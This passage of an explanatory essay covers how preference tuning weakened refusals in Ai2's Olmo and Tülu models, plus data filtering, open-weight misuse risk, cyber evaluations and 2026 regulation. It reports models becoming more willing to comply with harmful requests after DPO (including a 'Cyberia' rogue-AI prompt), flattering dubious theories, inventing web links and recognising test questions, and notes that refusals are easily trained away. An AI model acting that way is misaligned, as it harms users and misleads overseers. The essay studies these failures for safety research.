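If a cluster has ten features that accompany refusals, and in one pair six appear only in the rejected answer and one only in the chosen answer, $u$ for that pair is (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5. If $u$ averages −0.4 among pairs about crime stories and −0.05 among other pairs, $\Delta$ is −0.4 − (−0.05) = −0.35. This predicts that tuning will make the model less likely to refuse when the subject is a crime story. Subtracting the average for other pairs removes tendencies found throughout the dataset, such as longer chosen answers.

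Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO and compared the model's answers from before and after. The predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed ($R^2$ = 0.9). A second version of the method, which made predictions for particular kinds of prompt, reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. Both comparisons used prompts from Dolci, so they don't show how well the predictions hold for requests unlike the training data.

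The method found preference pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's account of the study, quotes a prompt set in "Cyberia", a fictional world without ethics, where a rogue AI must find a drug dealer. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. When the researchers asked a model about an illegally modified handgun, supposedly for a thriller, it refused before DPO and tried to help afterwards.

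All four models that Bhalla and colleagues tested complied with more harmful requests after DPO. They had tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B on Dolci, and Tülu 3 70B on its own preference data. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement, so DPO seems to have made them less inclined to refuse anything. Ai2's own results may show the same effect. The safety score of Tülu 3 405B fell from 87.7 after SFT to 85.5 after DPO, then rose to 86.7 after RLVR. A separate study, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, also found that Olmo 3 became less safe after DPO.

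Bhalla and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by changing only the DPO stage. Removing the pairs that caused it could stop the model from learning to comply, but could not make it safer than the SFT model. Their most successful method, reward shaping, adds a term inside $\sigma$ in the DPO formula. The term is positive when the unwanted behavior is stronger in the chosen answer than in the rejected one.

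At the start of training, $\sigma$ is 0.5 for every pair, and each pair pushes on the weights in proportion to $1 - \sigma$. If the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the added term is 2, $\sigma$ rises to 0.88 and the pair's push drops from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen answer refuses and the term is −2, the push grows to 0.88. A larger coefficient on the term can therefore make the model refuse more harmful requests than the original data would have taught it to.

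Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the general improvement from DPO. Steering, which alters the model's internal activity during training, worked only after the researchers redesigned it. They also tried training prompts that openly ask for the unwanted behavior, so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit, but dropped this method because it gave no consistent benefit.

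They had less success with narrower behaviors. DPO had made the Llama model more likely to flatter people who sent it dubious physics theories, invent web links on sensitive topics, recognize which test a question came from, and write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The repairs reduced all four behaviors on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. Filtering out the fan-fiction pairs did not stop the model from writing such stories, and the researchers found many more of them in the SFT data.

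Other work on Olmo 3 suggests that many behaviors don't come from a small set of examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers found that many habits from SFT reappeared even when they trained the model only on coding or reasoning examples. Refusal was the main exception, which may be why Bhalla and colleagues had more success with it.

Dasigi's finding that safety training is "largely orthogonal" to other skills first appeared on a slide about mixing data for SFT. There it means that adding safety examples has little effect on skills such as mathematics or coding. Bhalla and colleagues studied how general preference data affect safety at a later stage of training. Both findings can be true, but a developer who took Dasigi's as a general rule might see no need to test refusals again after DPO.

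Dasigi also said in the talk that "generalization in safety is low", and later evidence supports this. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* found that OLMo 2's harmful answers rose sharply between SFT and DPO, but only when the prompt also contained a distractor; the model still refused plain requests. The Tülu 3 team had no unseen safety test, so it would have had difficulty catching this kind of failure.

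All of these studies concern post-training, and a researcher could do much of the same work with Tülu 3. But *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) required Olmo's pre-training data. The Georgia Tech group estimated how strongly individual documents influenced Olmo 3's answers on tests of social and scientific reasoning. Scores for single documents are too noisy to be useful, so the group combined them by category, as an earlier version, *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), explains. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that the group sampled 5.68 million of about 1.26 billion documents and found that social reasoning drew unusually heavily on literature and other writing about people. When the group made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, its score on a test of social situations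 fell further than when it unlearned random ones. This supports a causal link between literature and social reasoning, although making a finished model forget a document is not the same as training it without that document.

### Cost, scale and what weights reveal on their own

Many university groups can run post-training experiments. Each of the controlled fine-tuning runs by Spiesberger and colleagues took two to three hours on eight GPUs. Pre-training is harder to reproduce, and Ai2 acknowledged in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) that universities and smaller laboratories often depend on open models because they "cannot reproduce them from scratch". None of these studies repeated Olmo 3's pre-training, so they relied on Ai2's word that the published data and code produce the published model. A skeptic could test part of that claim with less compute by resuming training from one checkpoint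 and comparing the result with the next checkpoint.

Even in post-training, cost limits what people try. *Fixing It in Post*, which compared Tülu 3's SFT data with another public dataset, says rigorous comparisons are largely absent because of computing costs. The filtering researchers saved money by training on 1 percent of Olmo 3's SFT data and adjusting only a small set of added weights. These shortcuts allow more experiments, but an effect seen in a quick run may not hold at full scale.

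It is also unclear how much of this applies to the strongest models. The largest model in the Goodfire study had 70 billion weights, and the faults it found were in Ai2's datasets. Leading companies use other data and, increasingly, other training methods. Still, any preference dataset could accidentally reward compliance in the wrong places, even one intended, like Dolci, to produce a good model. A company could run the same analysis on its private data. Goodfire hopes some will, since it is building the technique into a product.

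Outsiders can learn some of these things from weights alone. With the checkpoints from before and after DPO, they could have discovered that refusals had weakened, though not which examples were responsible. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method for inferring what a model learned in fine-tuning from directions in its weights. To check the method, the researchers sampled OLMo's training data. Mathematics made up 4.8 percent of the SFT examples and 7.7 percent of the preference data, but only 1.5 percent of the directions they found. Political content made up between 1.7 and 3.7 percent of the data and produced no directions. They suggest that a model can train on a subject without changing its behavior much, and point out that this OLMo was still very poor at mathematics. If the data had been secret, they could not have told whether a subject was missing from it or had left no trace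 in the weights.

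## Full release and the risk of misuse

Criminals can download anything from Ai2 that researchers can. No known statement by Dasigi addresses this risk. His findings on safety training cover how well a model learns to refuse harmful requests, but they don't show how he weighs the chance that someone will use a released model to break into a computer network or make a weapon. The public argument that openness makes AI more trustworthy comes from Ai2 and Hajishirzi.

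### The argument from trust

When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it described their training data only as having a "focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". Hajishirzi, then senior director of AI at Ai2, welcomed the release in a statement that GeekWire reported. She said meaningful progress also requires open data, transparent training methods, intermediate checkpoints and shared evaluations, and urged the industry to agree on "deeper, more verifiable standards of openness".

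Ai2 explained its reasons in more detail in July 2026, in *Who gets to understand AI?* It argued that researchers need the data, code and checkpoints to test a developer's safety claims, and that trust should come from evidence they can examine. One of its examples was a study of how models reason about drug names, in which scientists at two universities and a cancer center searched Olmo 3's training text. Ai2 also warned that without open models, a few companies would decide the field's technical direction.

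The Goodfire study supports this argument, since the researchers needed Ai2's data to find out which examples had weakened a model's refusals. But the argument is about whether a model behaves as its developer says it does. Ai2 doesn't discuss people who misuse a model that works as intended, and a complete record of the training wouldn't stop them. Outside scrutiny doesn't strictly require publication, either, because a company could let selected researchers inspect its data under an agreement. The company would then be choosing its own examiners, though, and the small laboratories Ai2 worries about might never get access.

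### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. In its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI wrote that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban the people responsible, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options, because other people can copy the model and run it on private machines.

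Anyone who can train a model further can also remove its safeguards by training it to stop refusing, because its refusals depend on the same weights as its other behavior. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. The institute uses open weights in some of its own safety research and isn't opposed to them, but it is concerned about models that have dangerous abilities.

Some safeguards fail even when no one has tampered with them. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which was then probably the strongest open-weight model. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack and stated no malicious purpose.

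In the latest official assessment of a leading open-weight model, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. CAISI (2026) published the assessment in July and updated it on 12 August. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

| Model | Average steps reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
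|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest closed US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it access. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the result is little evidence of how the model would do against a well-protected company. On a harder test, Kimi K3 could not run code of its own choosing through any of 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of them on average.

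AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare. At the developers' advertised rates, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro was also cheaper, costing $1.19 for one long run on the simulated network, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could afford about seventy runs with it for the price of one with Claude.

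### Marginal risk, file by file

None of this shows the marginal risk of a particular release, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor and his co-authors set out a framework for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which he discussed in TWIML AI's *Assessing the Risks of Open AI Models with Sayash Kapoor*. An assessor first names a specific threat, then works out how serious it is without open models and how well current defenses handle it. After that, the assessor looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse.

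The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found it unclear whether open models give people more information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than search engines and closed models do. Closed models don't reliably prevent misuse either. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

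The baseline also changes as developers release stronger open models. Moonshot reported that its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81 percent of the tasks on its in-house hacking test, and that a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7 percent. Judged by that test alone, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave attackers little that they didn't already have. But DeepSeek could have said something similar about whichever model came before its own, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one for which no developer accepts responsibility. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects to leaving such decisions to developers, who follow their own frameworks without outside oversight.

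Dasigi's demand goes beyond weights, so the question has to be asked separately for each thing he wants developers to publish:

| What the developer publishes | What it adds for a researcher | What it adds for someone intending harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The ability to run, examine and retrain the model privately | A working system that nobody monitors, with safeguards that can be removed |
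| Training data | A way to find leaked test questions and the sources of a behavior | Little if the text is already public; more if it gathers scattered dangerous material in one place |
| Recipe and code | The ability to repeat a stage of training or change it | Less trial and error for a group that can afford to train models; almost nothing for anyone else |
| Checkpoints | A record of when an ability or a behavior appeared | A version from before the developer added safeguards |

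Nobody seems to have measured these additions separately, so the right-hand column rests on reasoning. Most of the added danger seems to come with the weights, because someone who wants help with an attack needs a working model and has little use for the records of how Ai2 made it. Going from an open-weight model to a fully open one therefore probably adds much less risk than going from a closed model to an open-weight one. This favors Dasigi's position over that of companies that publish weights and keep the rest secret, because those companies have accepted most of the risk and withheld much of the scientific benefit.

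The recipe is the most troublesome exception. If published recipes help small teams catch up with the leading companies, as Dasigi's slides imply, they also help teams that don't care about safety. A group could also apply a recipe to a stronger model, keeping the parts that improve coding and leaving out the safety data. The risk depends on who lacks the knowledge in the recipe. A laboratory as strong as DeepSeek can work out a similar recipe on its own, and a lone criminal can't afford to use one on a large model. The groups in between gain the most, and they include the university laboratories that Ai2 wants to help.

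Releasing early checkpoints currently adds little risk of misuse, since people can already strip the refusals from a finished model. It would add more if developers found safeguards that were hard to remove, because an attacker could start from a checkpoint saved before developers added them.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can make a safeguard harder to remove by keeping the model from learning dangerous material during pre-training. The 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested this with knowledge about biological weapons. The researchers filtered documents on related topics out of the pre-training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models were substantially resistant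 to this training, whereas safeguards added after pre-training had tended to fail within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

They also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it. That limits how much filtering could do for a search agent like DR Tulu. Stephen Casper, one of the study's authors, argued in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that developers can nonetheless meaningfully reduce the risks of open weights.

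Moonshot's attempt to limit its model's hacking skills is less encouraging. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from training so that its open release would not push the limits of what freely available models could do. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's test, compared with 81 percent for the released model and 33.3 percent for the earlier Kimi K3. Filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement, or about a sixth.

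The difference probably has two causes. Attacking software draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve, whereas making a biological weapon depends more on specialized knowledge that a filter can pick out. The timing differed too. Moonshot's product site, Kimi, describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, so the cuts presumably came too late to remove anything K3 had learned in pre-training. Moonshot's figures don't show how quickly an outsider could restore the missing skill with further training.

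Publishing the filtered data would not undo the filtering, because the dangerous documents are no longer in it, but other parts of a full release could undermine it. The recipe includes the filter, and if the original collection is also public, comparing it with the filtered data would show which documents the developer considered dangerous. Retraining the model on those documents would take some effort, judging by *Deep Ignorance*, but putting them into a prompt would be easy.

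A developer could publish the filtered data and describe the filter in general terms, but withhold the filter itself and the documents it rejected. Outsiders could still repeat the training and search all the training data, but they could not check whether the filter had missed dangerous documents or removed harmless ones. They would have to take the developer's word on a question of safety, which is what Ai2 objects to. Still, this would be a small exception to full release, and the studies of Olmo that depended on its published data could have gone ahead without the rejected documents.

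### Rules for open models in 2026

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers share a model more widely as they show that it is safe, and restrict it where there is a credible threat of misuse. The authors want developers to base these decisions on evidence about each model instead of a general belief in openness. Governments have not adopted any approach this systematic.

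The European Union's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties if their developers publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. Developers must still publish a summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, as BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

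Olmo 3 falls well below that line. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per weight per token. The larger Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights, and Ai2 trained it on about 6 trillion tokens, so

$$6\times(3.2\times10^{10})\times(6\times10^{12})\approx1.2\times10^{24}$$

This is roughly a ninth of the threshold. The exemption does not require developers to release the full training data or the recipe, so a developer who releases only weights and basic documentation can qualify as easily as Ai2 can. European law therefore gives developers little reason to release as much as Dasigi asks.

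The United States appears to have no federal rule that sets separate safety duties for open models. Its most forceful action of 2026 concerned closed models. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not verify each customer's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. A developer could not disable open models that people had already downloaded.

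The Department of Energy promotes open-weight models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to go further and pay American developers for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin accepts that nobody can recall a downloaded model, but argues that an American ban would leave the world using Chinese models with weaker safeguards. This argument applies marginal risk to whole countries, and it is strongest for models no more capable than those China already gives away.

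### How far the concerns reach Olmo

Olmo is such a model. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights, about ninety times as many as the largest Olmo 3. Ai2 researcher Kyle Lo described Olmo 3 as competitive with the best open-weight models of comparable size, so anyone who wants a model of that kind already has others to choose from. Ai2's releases of late 2026 are even smaller. An attacker with enough hardware would do better with Kimi or GLM.

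The marginal risk from Olmo's weights is therefore probably very small, but this is an inference from the model's size and general ability. The official assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't cover Olmo, and Ai2's general test scores are a poor substitute for a misuse evaluation. Ai2 could commission a misuse evaluation and publish the results without any dangerous details, which would give outsiders evidence on the one safety question that its argument for openness doesn't address.

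In his slides, Dasigi sets no upper limit on the models his demand covers. Someone could agree with him about a model with 32 billion weights and still want a company to keep a far more capable one closed. The company might still be able to publish the recipe for that model without its weights, and researchers could try the same methods on smaller models.
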